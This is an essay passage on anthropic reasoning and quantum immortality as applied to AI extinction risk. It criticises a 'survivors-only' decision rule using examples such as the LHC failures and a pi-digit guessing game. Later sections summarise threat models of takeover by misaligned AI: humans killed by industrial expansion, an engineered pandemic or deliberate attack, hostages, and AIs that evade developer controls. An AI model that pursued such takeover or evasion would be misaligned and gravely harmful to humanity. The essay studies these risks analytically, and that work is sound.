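Another reader, Will Howard, objected that the reasoning would lead to bad decisions. In his game, a player draws a ball from a jar each round, puts it back, and loses if it is red. After many rounds, the player must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% risk of losing. Everyone who gets this far has never drawn a red ball, so everyone will think the jar is safe, even when it isn't. Howard later simulated the game and withdrew the objection. Most players with dangerous jars lose before they have to choose, so most of those who remain have safe ones.

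Imagine 1,000 players who each draw from a jar ten times, half with a 50% risk of death per draw and half with a 10% risk. About 174 players with the safer jar would survive, and at most one with the dangerous jar. A survivor with the dangerous jar would badly underestimate the risk, but a person who has survived ten draws is very unlikely to be that player.

### What still divides the sides

The remaining disagreement is mostly about other planets. Lukas Finnveden, who also commented on Rose's post, repeated the two-year example with two planets that share the same unknown level of risk. SIA again gives 36%, but SSA now gives 38.5%, because if one planet's people die, the survivors on the other make up a larger share of all observers.

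The gap grows with more planets but stays small under the self-sampling assumption (SSA) with an ordinary reference class. It disappears if some planets are dangerous and others safe, because survival is then not linked to the total number of observers. An anthropic shadow is therefore possible only for facts that all planets share, such as a law of physics that is equally deadly everywhere.

A complete shadow also requires an unusual reference class. Suppose there are very many planets, and an observer in year two counts only people in year two as relevantly like herself. Some planets will still have people in year two whether the risk is high or low, so finding herself among them is not evidence about the risk, and the probability of high risk stays at 50%. Finnveden calls this a wild reference class and notes that the original paper on the shadow does not argue for one. Toby Crisford,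 who had argued against the shadow in an earlier post, also found that other planets could support it only with a strange reference class.

The writer Scott Alexander, another participant, is less troubled by this, because he thinks anthropic reasoning always involves some strangeness. He points out that most planets cannot support life, yet people are not surprised to live on one that can. Trammell answers that a long history of life on Earth shows only that Earth is hospitable, not that planets in general are. A decision about what to do on Earth should depend on how dangerous Earth is.

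Thomas avoids choosing a reference class. He thinks people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, and that a theory of what to believe when they have no idea who they are should not overturn this. A defender of SSA can reject that premise, but she still gets only a small adjustment unless she also limits the reference class to people at her own stage of history.

### How many collider failures?

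The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, broke down in September 2008, shortly before it was due to produce its first collisions. Some people feared that the collisions could destroy the Earth, and joked that survivors could therefore only ever see the machine fail. Yudkowsky (2008), in *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?*, asked whether 10, 20 or 50 failures should make people suspect that a working collider would destroy the world, just as they would eventually suspect a trick if a coin kept landing heads. He added that this first failure might be too early to count, since the machine would not yet have been producing collisions even without the breakdown.

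In the comments, Z. M. Davis started a calculation with odds of a billion to one against the machine being deadly. If it is deadly, survivors are certain to see it fail, since they would be dead if it had worked. If it is harmless, it fails one time in five. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds that it is deadly by five. Thirteen failures multiply them by 5^13, or about 1.2 billion, which makes the machine slightly more likely to be deadly than not.

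A commenter called simon replied that no number of failures should have any effect. The machine fails before it can do any harm, so it is just as likely to fail whether or not it is deadly. It is easiest to see who is right with starting odds of one to one and 1,000 equally likely cases:

| | Deadly if it works | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| The machine fails | 100 | 100 |
| The machine works | 400, with no survivors | 400 |

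Someone who sees a failure is in one of the 200 cases in the top row. Half of those cases involve a deadly machine, so she has learned nothing about the danger from seeing the failure.

Davis is right that all the survivors of a deadly machine see a failure, compared with a fifth of the survivors of a harmless one. But the calculation leaves out the evidence from survival. Of the 600 cases with survivors, only 100 involve a deadly machine, so being alive lowers the probability that the machine is deadly from 1/2 to 1/6. Seeing a failure then raises it back to 1/2. The table of eruptions shows the same two opposing effects.

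Yudkowsky defended a version of Davis's reasoning in the comments. He kept the probability of danger fixed while assuming that he had survived, which he described as using SSA without SIA. He said he knew the approach was wrong but had nothing better. In effect, he counted only people who are alive after the machine's first attempt, the unusual reference class that a complete shadow requires.

Even on Davis's assumptions, other explanations would become more likely than the deadly one. A hundred failures in a row would suggest a design fault, because a fault would also make failure nearly certain and was much more likely from the start. One commenter thought a secret group of saboteurs was more plausible than a machine that could destroy the world. No long run of failures occurred, and the collider started operating in late 2009.

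The collider's official safety study relies partly on the fact that the solar system has survived natural collisions of the same kind for billions of years. Ćirković and colleagues object that this is no reassurance, because observers could only find that their solar system had survived. If Thomas is right, the study's argument is sound. People who think he is wrong can take similar reassurance from the bound based on Earth's formation date.

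### Keeping the machine ready for a disaster

Yudkowsky also asked whether, after the collider had failed 100 times, people should keep it ready and try to switch it on only after a disaster such as nuclear terrorism or a global economic crash. If the collider is deadly, this plan would work like Turchin's "universal problem solver", leaving survivors only in branches where no such disaster happened. The plan applies the survivors-only rule to a decision about what to do, rather than to a question about what to believe.

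A commenter called Yvain answered with an example of ten branches. A terrorist attack will happen in one of them, and people in the other nine will live in peace whatever the policy is. When the machine destroys the branch with the attack, the people there lose their lives as well as their security, and nobody in the other nine is any better off.

If a peaceful branch is worth 100 and one that has suffered an attack is worth 20, the average without the machine is 92. With the machine, the average is 90 if an empty branch counts as zero, but 100 under the survivors-only rule. Under that rule, destroying the attacked branch is therefore better, even though life there is still worth living.

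The economist Robin Hanson said that even if some version of him always survived somewhere, he would not want to kill off most of the others. Vladimir Nesov compared the plan to shooting yourself in the head when someone steps on your foot, so that you are less likely to feel the pain. Another commenter pointed out that a machine that has failed 100 times in a row will probably fail again, so the plan would not reliably remove the bad branch.

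### What survival shows about AI

These arguments all concern dangers that have been present for a long time, but the danger from powerful AI is new. If no AI system so far has been able to kill everyone, we would be alive today whether a much more capable system would be deadly or safe, so our survival favours neither view. No anthropic shadow is needed to explain this, because neither view would have been tested yet.

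Even if AI had already been dangerous for a few years, our survival would be only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. After four years of survival, the probability of the higher risk falls only from 50% to about 40%. A long record could eventually show which is right, but only if the risk stayed the same. Each new system may be more capable than the last, so surviving weaker systems is little evidence that stronger ones are safe.

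Smaller incidents are more informative. If an AI system breaks into a company's computers or evades its developers' controls, people are still alive to investigate. They may miss or hide an incident, but the need for survivors doesn't bias what they can find. In the formula of Ćirković and colleagues, Q and the correction are both 1 when everyone is sure to survive an event, so the true rate equals the observed rate. Believers in the shadow and their critics can therefore learn the same things from such incidents.

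They would disagree only about close calls that could easily have killed everyone. If humanity had a 50% chance of surviving each one, the same formula would at most double the estimated rate, while Thomas would leave it unchanged. Either way, a close call would be evidence of danger, not of some protection against it.

### A war as a sign of survival

Some people extend the anthropic shadow argument to the future. The blog essay *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (akarlin, 2025) starts from strong SSA, which counts moments of experience instead of people. akarlin argues that worlds that survive powerful AI will contain vastly more such moments, including memories and simulations of the present, than worlds that do not, so the present moment probably belongs to a world that survives.

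akarlin's essay assumes that the anthropic reasoning is valid, though akarlin accepts that philosophers dispute it. On that assumption, if powerful AI is close and very hard to make safe, something must delay it before the early 2030s without killing everyone. akarlin considers two possibilities most likely. An AI-assisted biological attack might make people everywhere reject the technology, or a war between the United States and China over Taiwan might destroy the factories that make the most advanced chips.

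The argument wrongly treats what survivors will find as what people should expect now. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a war that delays AI, and humanity has a 50% chance of surviving AI after such a war and a 10% chance without one. Humanity then survives after a war in 5% of all futures and without one in 9%, so a historian in a future where humanity survived should think it about 36% likely that there had been a war. But people today could be heading for any of these futures, including those where humanity dies out, so they should still expect a 10% chance of war.

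The two main anthropic theories, SIA and SSA, do not raise the chance of war either once people take account of how early they live. If a surviving humanity has a thousand times as many people as one that dies out, SIA leaves the chance of war at 10%, through the same cancellation as in the doomsday argument. SSA lowers it to about 6%, because war makes a long future more likely.

Simulations could change these results. A surviving civilisation might simulate the 2020s so often that most moments like the present would occur inside its computers. But the survival that matters would then already have happened to the people who built the simulation, and it would give the people inside no assurance that they will survive too.

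Turchin, who takes the future version of the shadow more seriously, commented on akarlin's essay that a five-year delay would not be enough. A war would have to lead to many more people living at roughly our stage of development than had lived before it, which he thinks would take about 1,000 years. He imagines constant drone attacks destroying every large data centre and chip factory while small workshops keep making drones.

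Another commenter compared the theory to a belief that God has given human souls the power to protect civilisation. Turchin replied that life's survival on Earth is already a kind of miracle, since the planet has come close to freezing over or overheating several times. A selection effect may explain why observers find such luck in their past, but it doesn't make further luck more likely, because people whose luck later runs out also exist until it does.

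There are ordinary reasons to worry about a war over Taiwan, and akarlin gives several, including China's military build-up, competition over AI and the world's dependence on Taiwanese chips. In May 2025, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a war between the United States and China before 2035 at 13%. If competition over AI helps to cause a war, the war will be evidence of how intense that competition was. But a chip shortage that would have happened whether or not AI was deadly is not a sign of future survival, and neither was the collider's mechanical fault.

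## Whether an AI catastrophe would meet the argument's conditions

Someone could accept the argument from branching and still find that it does not apply to AI, because it covers only certain kinds of death. Under Tegmark's conditions, adapted to AI, a catastrophe qualifies only if it happens in some branches but not others, leaves no observers in the branches where it happens, and comes without warning.

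### Guessing a digit of pi

Miller and Turchin describe an experiment that separates deaths that vary between branches from deaths that do not. A woman who believes in quantum immortality guesses the tenth digit of pi and goes to sleep. Someone then tosses seven coins, and quantum chance determines how they land. She survives the night if her guess was right or if all seven coins land heads. Otherwise she dies in her sleep.

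Her guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and the coins have a 1 in 128 chance of all landing heads. Out of 1,280 equally likely cases:

| | Cases | Cases in which she survives |
|---|---|---|
| Right guess | 128 | 128 |
| Wrong guess | 1,152 | 9 |

She survives in 137 cases and guessed right in 128 of them, or 93.4%. A commenter on the essay derives the same figure with a formula:

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/128) = 93.4%

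So if she wakes up and has not yet looked up the digit, she should be 93.4% confident that she guessed it correctly. But a believer in quantum immortality is certain the evening before that she will wake up, so it seems she could already be 93.4% confident when she goes to bed, even though she just made the guess at random. With ten coins, which are less likely to save her, her confidence would rise to 99.1%. Miller and Turchin say this appears nonsensical, because her guess is either right in every branch or wrong in every branch.

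In the AI version, there is a 10% chance that those who warn of catastrophe are wrong. If they are right, humanity has a 1 in 128 chance of surviving by quantum luck. The numbers are the same, so a woman who began 90% confident that AI was deadly would become 93.4% confident that it was not, merely because she expected to survive. The survivors-only formula has the same effect, because it rescales the probabilities of all outcomes with survivors, whatever the source of the uncertainty.

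### Following one person's path

Turchin also gives a rival answer. The woman's guess has a 90% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, all seven coins still land heads in some branch, and quantum immortality guarantees that she will wake up there. If it is right, she wakes up anyway. Since she survives either way, she learns nothing about the digit from surviving. She should expect, with 90% confidence, to wake up and find that her guess was wrong and all seven coins landed heads.

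The two answers rely on different ideas of personal identity. Under the first, called "state-dependent", she counts as a random member of the group of everyone who wakes up with a mind like hers. Under the second, called "path-dependent", she continues from the evening into the branches that develop from her.

Turchin sees a serious problem with the path-dependent view. If a machine makes several copies of a person one after another, each from the copy before, her chance of being the last one halves at every step. If it makes all the copies at once, she is equally likely to be any of them. No one could tell from the finished copies which method the machine had used, so her chances would depend on something no present observation could reveal. A commenter disagrees that this is a problem, because chances often depend on how a situation came about. If a coin toss decides whether you draw from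 a bag with one red ball or a bag with 1,000 blue ones, your chance of getting the red ball is 50%, however many blue balls there are.

In defence of the state-dependent answer, Turchin imagines ten people who each guess a different digit. One of them is certain to be right, while the expected number of survivors among the other nine is only 9/128, or about 0.07. Anyone who wakes up should therefore bet on having guessed correctly. This is good advice for bets made in the morning, but if the woman bets in the evening, and her family will collect the winnings whether or not she survives, she should bet as if her chance of having guessed correctly is 10%.

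Turchin says that quantum immortality is path-dependent if it rests on many worlds. If so, the person in the experiment can rescale the weights of the branches that follow a wrong guess, but branching gives her no reason to think a wrong guess less likely. Suppose waking up is worth 100 to her after a right guess and 60 after a wrong one. The survivors-only rule gives the experiment a score of about 97, because nearly all the survivors guessed right. The path-dependent calculation keeps her chance of guessing right at 10%, so the score is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 60 = 64.

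The difference is greatest if there are no coins. A wrong guess then kills her in every branch, so even by her own theory she has a 90% chance of dying. Under the survivors-only rule, she would still ignore that chance and treat her guess as certain to be right.

In the journal version of the essay, Turchin and Miller (2025) conclude that someone who believes in both quantum immortality and a high risk from AI must reject or go beyond simple Bayesian reasoning, the standard method of revising probabilities from evidence. One option they consider is treating events such as a war over Taiwan as signs that one will survive, but even this could apply only to events that depend on chance, not to something fixed, such as a digit of pi.

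### Why alignment is like the digit

A forum post, *Quantum versus logical bombs*, applies the distinction to all of humanity. In its example, a madwoman has connected a bomb that would painlessly end all life to a computer calculating the 10^100th digit of pi. The bomb will go off unless the digit is zero. For €5, you can replace this trigger with a quantum one that spares everyone in branches with a total weight of 1/10.

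The chance of survival is 10% with either trigger, but the digit of pi will save humanity in every branch or in none, while the quantum trigger is certain to leave survivors in some branches. The post's author expects most people to pay, because losing all of humanity seems much worse than losing nine tenths of its weight. One commenter compares this to people on ten planets who must choose between a 90% chance that they all die and the certain destruction of nine planets. Another thinks something has gone badly wrong if an ethical decision depends on how someone interprets quantum theory.

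The author then asks how small the surviving weight could get before people would stop paying. By ordinary standards, a quantum trigger with a surviving weight of 1 in 10,000 would be far more dangerous than the original trigger. Someone who would pay no matter how small the weight was has accepted quantum immortality.

An immortalist therefore has a strong reason to replace the trigger. The survivors-only rule gives no reason to spend even €5 on replacing it, because the rule ignores both kinds of extinction. So even someone who accepts the argument from branching should reject the rule for a danger that is the same in every branch.

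The difficulty of aligning AI, or making it reliably pursue the goals people intend, is largely a danger of this kind. If the methods available when developers build a very powerful system cannot control it, a coin landing differently in another branch will not make them work there. Miller and Turchin think the difficulty of alignment is even more widely shared than the woman's digit. In a large enough universe, someone just like her may play the same game with a different digit and win. But alignment is as hard for distant civilisations as for ours, so an infinite universe would not provide survivors either.

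They suggest that other influences on survival may be similar for every civilisation, such as how well intelligent beings cooperate and whether AI arrives long before or after other dangerous technologies. A person can be very uncertain about such facts even if they are the same in every branch.

### Whether any branch would survive

Other influences on AI risk depend on chance, including who becomes a researcher, which laws a government passes and whether a war interrupts the supply of chips. In one online exchange, two people disagreed about whether chance differences in these factors guarantee that someone survives.

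The first argued that AI research might kill everyone in every branch that develops from the present. He compared this to a bug in a computer program. If the program gives 62 when the correct answer is 63, it will give 62 in almost every later branch, because the bug was there before the branches separated. Humanity's fate might be settled in the same way, even though nobody can yet predict it. He had hope because his own knowledge was limited, not because there are many branches.

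The second replied that "almost every branch" is very different from "every branch". If cosmic rays have a one-in-a-trillion chance of changing any given part of a computer's memory, and a calculation fails only when they change 200 parts at once, the chance of failure is 10^−2,400. A civilisation doing 10^22 calculations a second would expect to wait about 10^2,370 years to see one fail, yet the calculation still fails in some branches. Since the world is far less orderly than a computer, he thought it overwhelmingly likely that humanity survives AI in some branch. But he agreed that most of the uncertainty about AI comes from people's ignorance rather than quantum chance.

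If he is right, an immortalist is guaranteed that some branches will have survivors, but perhaps only branches of minute weight, which would not reassure anyone who counts branches by weight. The survivors would also have lived only through extraordinary accidents, so she could not assume that their world would be like the present one.

Another online debate was about how small the weight of the surviving branches might be. One participant thought that if humanity is heading for disaster, saving it now would probably take more than 75 well-chosen quantum events. If each had two equally weighted results, the branches where all 75 went the right way would have a total weight of 2^−75, or about one in 4 × 10^22. He expected the physical state of the world to make either survival or disaster almost inevitable, although nobody knows which.

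His opponents replied that such a small weight is hard to reconcile with the belief that individuals can make a difference. If a researcher's work reduces the risk from AI by one part in ten billion, then quantum chance must have affected humanity's prospects by about that much, because it helped decide whether her parents conceived her or someone else. That effect is vastly larger than 2^−75. He accepted that chance has great influence over decades, since it can change who is born, but thought it has much less over a few years. His opponents answered that illness, scandal and the weather can change how much useful work people do even in a single year.

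### Splitting the timeline

If chance alone does not produce enough variety among branches, people could try to add some. Sempere (2022), in *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*, proposed using quantum measurements to decide important matters, so that the branches would face different dangers. Suppose a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening in each of two branches. If it must happen in both or neither, the chance that at least one branch survives is 50%. If the branches are independent, that chance rises to 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. The total weight of the surviving branches would not increase on average, and nobody's own chance of survival would improve.

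The decisions would have to be big enough to affect the risk of extinction. Choosing the colour of a house at random would split the world but leave that risk the same in both branches. Sempere suggested that a large charitable funder, Open Philanthropy, might use a quantum random number to decide whether to invest in OpenAI. People could also make quantum randomness more widely available, for example through websites and cryptocurrency contracts. He thought this might cost less than $10 million to set up.

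The source of the random numbers matters. A similar proposal, *Ontological uncertainty and diversifying our quantum portfolio*, points out that true random number generators often rely on quantum physics, but pseudorandom generators, which calculate each number from a starting value, are more common. If the starting value is the same in every branch, the decision will be too, and the number is no more useful than a digit of pi.

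The woman in the pi experiment would be sure to survive in some branches if a quantum device chose her guess, giving each of the ten digits equal weight. The digit of pi would be the same in every branch, but her guess would vary and be right in one tenth of them. Different branches could similarly try different approaches to alignment, but this would help only if at least one of the approaches worked.

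Suppose there is a 40% chance that no approach works, and that otherwise each branch has a one-in-six chance of catastrophe. The overall risk in each branch is 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 50%, as in Sempere's example. Splitting the world into two independent branches raises the chance that at least one survives from 50% to only 0.6 × 35/36, or about 58%. No number of further splits could raise it above 60%.

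Sempere later added a note saying he was less excited about the idea, and quoted two comments that had changed his mind. According to the first, deliberate splitting was astronomically unlikely to decide whether any branch survived, because "there are so, so many branches" already. According to the second, random molecular movements probably affect how parents' DNA recombines when eggs and sperm form, so different branches soon contain people with somewhat different genes. Within a few hundred years at most, societies in different branches should have diverged substantially without deliberate splitting.

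One answer in the discussion was that survival by unaided chance might require very strange events, such as the sudden deaths of one AI researcher after another until the world took notice. Deliberately making decisions at random could produce more ordinary surviving branches. But Sempere admitted that when people know which option is best, choosing at random makes the outcome worse on average.

Another commenter showed that splitting also makes a catastrophe in some branch more likely. Suppose investing in AI research would either create a 98% risk of catastrophe or remove one, and nobody knows which. Deciding by an ordinary coin toss gives an overall risk of 49%. If a quantum coin makes each choice in half of the branches by weight, half of humanity's future is certainly safe, but the other half has a 98% chance of catastrophe. The plan appeals to people who particularly want someone to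 survive somewhere, but people who particularly want no branch to suffer a catastrophe have an equal reason to oppose it.

### The lonely survivor

Even a danger that does vary between branches has to kill everyone, or somebody will be left to experience the result. In October 2025, Turchin considered what a believer in quantum immortality should expect if an AI killed almost everyone but some version of her always lived. He described several possibilities:

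- The AI breaks down or simply fails to kill her, and she lives on in the ruins, perhaps with a few others.
- It keeps her as a hostage, for experiments or for some future bargain with aliens.
- It keeps her and many others alive to suffer.
- Aliens rescue her, a friendly AI elsewhere revives her, or she wakes up from a dream or a simulation.
- She becomes part of the AI, perhaps because it has copied her mind into a computer.
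- She has been living in a simulation run by a hostile AI all along, and it fails to shut down completely.

Some of these fates could be pleasant, and Turchin thinks even a hostage might have a good life. But he expects killer drones to hunt the survivors of the initial attack through a ruined world. As their number dwindled, the believer would remain among them, probably badly injured. These prospects follow from the path-dependent view. On the state-dependent view, the believer should mostly expect to find herself in a world where AI never attacked, because far more people like her live in such worlds.

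In each case, at least one observer remains, so the survivors-only rule counts the outcome.

### Takeover without extinction

An AI that seized power might not kill everyone. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (autumn 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance of human extinction if AIs whose goals conflict with their developers' intentions take over. He estimates that, on average, such a takeover would kill about half of the people now alive. Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject.

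He thinks humans would most likely die as a by-product of industrial growth. If AIs cared nothing for people and had no other reason to spare them, they might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials. But protecting people would probably delay this growth by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually control. So even a very weak wish to keep humans alive might be enough. AIs might have such a wish of their own, or expect some other civilisation to reward them for sparing humans.

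Greenblatt puts the chance that such a motive exists and is sufficient at about 70%. It might not be sufficient if the AIs were very impatient, or if several were competing and could not risk even a small delay. A reader of the notes thought there was at most a 10–15% chance that AIs would care even slightly about human survival, mainly because any alignment method good enough to make them care would probably also have prevented the takeover.

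Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, replied in 2026 that AI would probably kill either very few people or almost everyone:

| Outcome | Levin's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI kills fewer than 1% of people | 63% |
| AI kills between 1% and 99% | 8% |
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions | 29% |

Levin's figures cover all futures, while Greenblatt's assume an AI takeover. If a takeover happens, Levin expects about 89% of people to die. He argues that a system capable of killing half of humanity would usually be capable of killing the rest, just as most air crashes that kill anyone kill either a few passengers or all of them. He also doubts that a hostile AI would calmly calculate what it would lose by sparing people, because present systems often seem irrational when they defy their users.

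The last row of Levin's table combines extinction, which the survivors-only rule ignores, with the survival of a remnant of humanity in a zoo, which the rule counts. The 29% is therefore an upper limit on what the rule excludes.

Greenblatt's definition of death creates a similar problem. He counts people as dead if an AI alters their minds so much, without their consent, that they become very different people, or if it copies their minds into a computer against their considered wishes. These people or copies might still have experiences and notice their situation. If so, humanity could be extinct by his definition while observers remained.

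### Whether the AI is an observer

An AI that killed every human would usually outlast them. If the AI is an observer, the outcome has a survivor, so the person deciding has to put a value on a world that belongs to the AI.

In the original example, the risky act has a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of survival worth 101, and the safe act is worth 100. Suppose the chooser values a world of AI observers at 10. If she is certain that the AIs would be observers, the risky act scores 0.1 × 101 + 0.9 × 10 = 19.1. If she is certain that they would not be, it still scores 101.

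She is more likely to be unsure. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the AIs would be observers, the outcomes that count are human survival, with a probability of 0.1, and a world of AI observers, with a probability of 0.09. The score is

(0.1 × 101 + 0.09 × 10) ÷ 0.19 = 57.9

and the safe act is clearly better. The risky act wins only if the chance that the AIs would be observers is below about one in 800. This threshold is so low because the risky act offers just one extra point. A much larger prize could outweigh even certainty that the AIs would be observers. But someone who uses the rule to accept a great danger for a small benefit has to be almost certain that the AIs would not be observers.

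The argument from branching gives some support for counting only human observers, because a woman who dies cannot expect to have the experiences of the AI that killed her. But she cannot expect to have her neighbours' experiences either. If the AI doesn't count because it is not her successor, she should also ignore any future in which she dies and her neighbours live. The rule then applies only to her own life, and a government cannot use it to decide which risks to take with everyone else's.

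### Sudden and gradual takeovers

O'Brien limits the argument in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* to deaths with no delay between the branching and the person's awareness of her fate. An AI takeover would probably take much longer. Redwood Research counts extinction as a result of takeover if it happens within 300 years. In the scenario Greenblatt considers most likely to cause extinction, the AIs already hold power and humans die as factories and power plants spread across the planet, so people would have time to see their deaths coming.

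Levin expects that people who learned the oceans were about to boil would fight back. They would either defeat the AI before it became too strong or give it a reason to exterminate them. He expects armies, hospitals, power grids and factories to limit the deaths until these defences fail, and then deaths could rise very quickly. Extinction might therefore come suddenly, but only after a struggle that everyone knew about.

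A faster attack is possible. Greenblatt thinks AIs might kill large numbers of people to make a takeover more likely to succeed, especially if they were too weak to be confident of winning otherwise. Both writers mention an engineered pandemic as one method. But even a very fast disease would leave people time to fall ill, hear the news and fear for themselves. Earlier failed attempts by weaker systems could also kill many people and warn the rest.

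Even an instant attack would fail O'Brien's condition if the branches had separated long before it. Suppose a quantum event in a laboratory leads researchers to choose a deadly AI design in one branch and a safe one in another, and three years later the deadly AI kills everyone in a fraction of a second. During those three years, people in the doomed branch are alive and don't know which branch they are in, so the case fails the condition even if they never see the attack coming.

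This makes it hard for an AI catastrophe to vary between branches and also come without delay after they separate. Quantum chance influences the outcome most over decades, by affecting who is born and what they decide, but people in a branch that separates that early live for decades before the catastrophe. If branches separate just before an attack, the delay is short, but the AI's abilities and goals are largely settled by then, so few branches would still turn out differently.

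### How much of the risk qualifies

Greenblatt's estimates allow a rough upper limit. He divides the 25% chance of extinction after a takeover among three causes, whose rounded figures add up to 24%:

| Cause of extinction | Chance, given a takeover | How well it fits the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | Poorly, because people would probably notice |
| AIs that want to kill people or change them drastically | 4% | Only if death is instant and leaves no altered survivors |
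| The takeover itself | 5% | Only if the attack is instant |

Three quarters of takeovers leave human survivors, so the survivors-only rule already counts them. The argument from branching also cannot exclude takeovers in which people notice the industrial growth, which leaves about 9% of takeovers. This is an upper limit, because even these qualify only if the AI kills everyone at once and a quantum event immediately beforehand determines whether it does. Levin's figures give a higher limit, because he expects a much larger share of takeovers to end in extinction or leave only a tiny remnant of humanity. But he also expects humans to resist, so few of those takeovers would come without warning.

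An AI catastrophe could be designed to fit the argument. Turchin's deal with a hostile AI would fit if a quantum device determined at the last moment whether humanity lived, the killing was instant and complete, and the AI was not an observer. Neither Greenblatt nor Levin describes such a catastrophe. They are concerned about AI systems that people have failed to align, and the reasons for that failure would probably be the same in nearly every branch.

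## Choosing between building and delaying under each view

Suppose a developer can build a powerful AI system now or delay it for several years to make it safer. As an illustration, say that building now carries a 20% chance of human extinction, and that the future is worth 100 if humanity survives. Delaying cuts the chance of extinction to 5%, but people wait longer for the benefits, so the future is worth only 95 if humanity survives. To give the survivors-only rule its best case, suppose for now that any extinction would be instant, leave no observers and depend on quantum chance at the last moment.

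| Treatment of extinction | Build now | Delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it and rescale | 100 | 95 | Build |
| Count it at zero | 80 | 90.25 | Delay |
| Count it as a loss of 100 | 60 | 85.25 | Delay |

If the risk of extinction from building rose to 99%, a developer who ignores outcomes that no one survives would still score building at 100 and go ahead. Counting extinction as zero would lower the score to 1.

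Even if extinction is counted, with a value of zero, building now is better when survival afterwards is worth more than about 113 or when the risk from building is below 9.75%. Delay also has to reduce the risk enough to make up for the five points lost by waiting. If it only brought the risk down to 16%, it would score 79.8, slightly less than building now. The reduction could be that small if a rival built a similar system in the meantime.

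The benefit of delay also depends on how people use the time. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the main danger of superintelligence is the power it gives people, which they could use to find cheap ways of causing mass death. Alignment work does not remove that danger, and it speeds up the development of AI products by making them more attractive. He would rather people strengthened governance and defences outside the AI companies. If he is right, several years of alignment work alone might not bring the risk close to 5%.

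### When a catastrophe leaves survivors

Suppose that one catastrophe in ten leaves a few people alive and suffering, like the hostages and hunted survivors that Turchin imagines in *Quantum Immortality and AI Risk*. Building now would have an 80% chance of a good future, an 18% chance of extinction and a 2% chance of suffering survivors. The figures for delay would be 95%, 4.5% and 0.5%.

If the suffering survivors' future is worth −100, the rule scores building at

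(0.80 × 100 + 0.02 × (−100)) ÷ 0.82 = 95.1

and delay at

(0.95 × 95 + 0.005 × (−100)) ÷ 0.955 = 94.0

so the developer should still build. If that future is worth −300, the scores are 90.2 and 92.9, and she should delay. The choice changes at about −160.

If a future with suffering survivors is worth −100, the possibility of it lowers building's score by 4.9 points under the rule, but by only two, from 80 to 78, if extinction counts as zero. Part of the difference comes from rescaling, which raises the probability of suffering survivors from 2% to 2.4%. Most of it arises because, when every catastrophe killed everyone, ignoring extinction was equivalent to valuing it at 100. A catastrophe worth −100 is 200 points below that value, compared with 100 points below zero.

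This extra weight grows with the danger. If building had a 99% chance of catastrophe, about 91% of the outcomes with survivors would be bad, and the rule would score building at −82. At that level of risk, the rule favours building only if fewer than about one catastrophe in 3,900 leaves suffering survivors. So a developer who uses the rule to justify a risk this large has to be almost certain that a catastrophe would kill everyone.

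The rule can also discourage her from saving people. Suppose she could build shelters that would let a few people survive one catastrophe in ten, with hard lives worth 50. The shelters raise the score for building from 80 to 81 if extinction counts as zero, but lower it from 100 to 98.8 under the rule.

### Uncertainty about the rule

A developer may be unsure whether the rule is right. One way to decide is to weight each view's scores by her confidence in it. Let q be her confidence in the rule, and suppose she gives the rest to the view that extinction counts as zero. Going back to catastrophes that kill everyone, building is better if

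100q + 80(1 − q) > 95q + 90.25(1 − q)

Building scores five points higher than delay under the rule, and delay scores 10.25 points higher than building under the other view. Building is therefore the better choice overall only if q, the weight given to the rule, is above 10.25 ÷ 15.25, or about 67%.

Few people have good reason to be that confident. Even Turchin puts the probability of quantum immortality at only about 50%, and confidence in the rule should be lower, because someone can expect to survive and still care about the branches where she dies. If q were 50%, building would score 90 and delaying would score 92.6.

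The threshold rises if future generations count. Suppose their lives add 1,000 to the value of any future in which humanity survives. Under the rule, both options gain 1,000, so building still leads by five points. If extinction counts as zero, building gains 800 and delay gains 950, so delay leads by 160.25, and q has to be above 97% for building to be the better choice. The threshold would stay at 67% if building now improved the distant future in the same proportion as the near future, because every value in the example would then grow by the same factor.

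Someone who fully accepts the argument from branching may still find that much of the extinction risk does not meet its conditions. Suppose she leaves out the extinctions that meet them and counts the others as zero. In this example, building then scores higher than delay only if at least about 73% of the extinction risk meets the conditions. On a generous reading of Greenblatt's estimates, about three eighths of the risk might meet them, in which case delay scores 92.0 and building 86.5.

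The 67% threshold assumes that a point is worth the same under both views. An objector can say that such comparisons are meaningless because nothing determines how much a point under one view is worth under another. The threshold would fall to 17% if a point under the rule were worth ten times as much as a point under the other view, and rise to 95% if it were worth a tenth as much.

The developer could reply that the two views share a scale, since they agree about the value of every outcome with survivors. On both views, a future worth 100 is five points better than one worth 95. But they disagree about how much a five-point lead matters when survival is uncertain. Under the rule, the lead matters as much when the chance of survival is one in a million as when survival is certain. Someone who rejects the rule would say that a five-point lead is worth almost nothing when the chance of survival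 is that low.

Another approach avoids putting the views on a common scale. Bostrom suggests that a person-affecting view might be one caucus in a "moral parliament", where each view has delegates in proportion to a person's confidence in it and the delegates bargain over what to do. Delegates for the survivors-only rule would be easy to bargain with because they do not care whether the risk is 5% or 20%. They would accept delay if the others agreed to something that made the survivors' future at least five points better.

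### Consent

The developer's choice also affects people who think the rule is wrong. If they count extinction as zero, building now leaves them 10.25 points worse off than delaying.

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares AI companies to a taxi driver at a bridge that is starting to open. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers, and they refuse. Häggström, who also criticised Bostrom's model, says that AI companies have asked almost nobody. He thinks the companies have even more reason for restraint than the driver, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk and eight billion lives are at stake.

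A driver who ignored outcomes that no one in his car survives would see the jump as a way to save five minutes with no downside. He might think his passengers were confused about probability or death, but that would not entitle him to jump.

The developer cannot show that the risk was acceptable by arguing that everyone who lives through the launch will be glad she went ahead. Survivors would be just as glad after a launch with a 99% risk.

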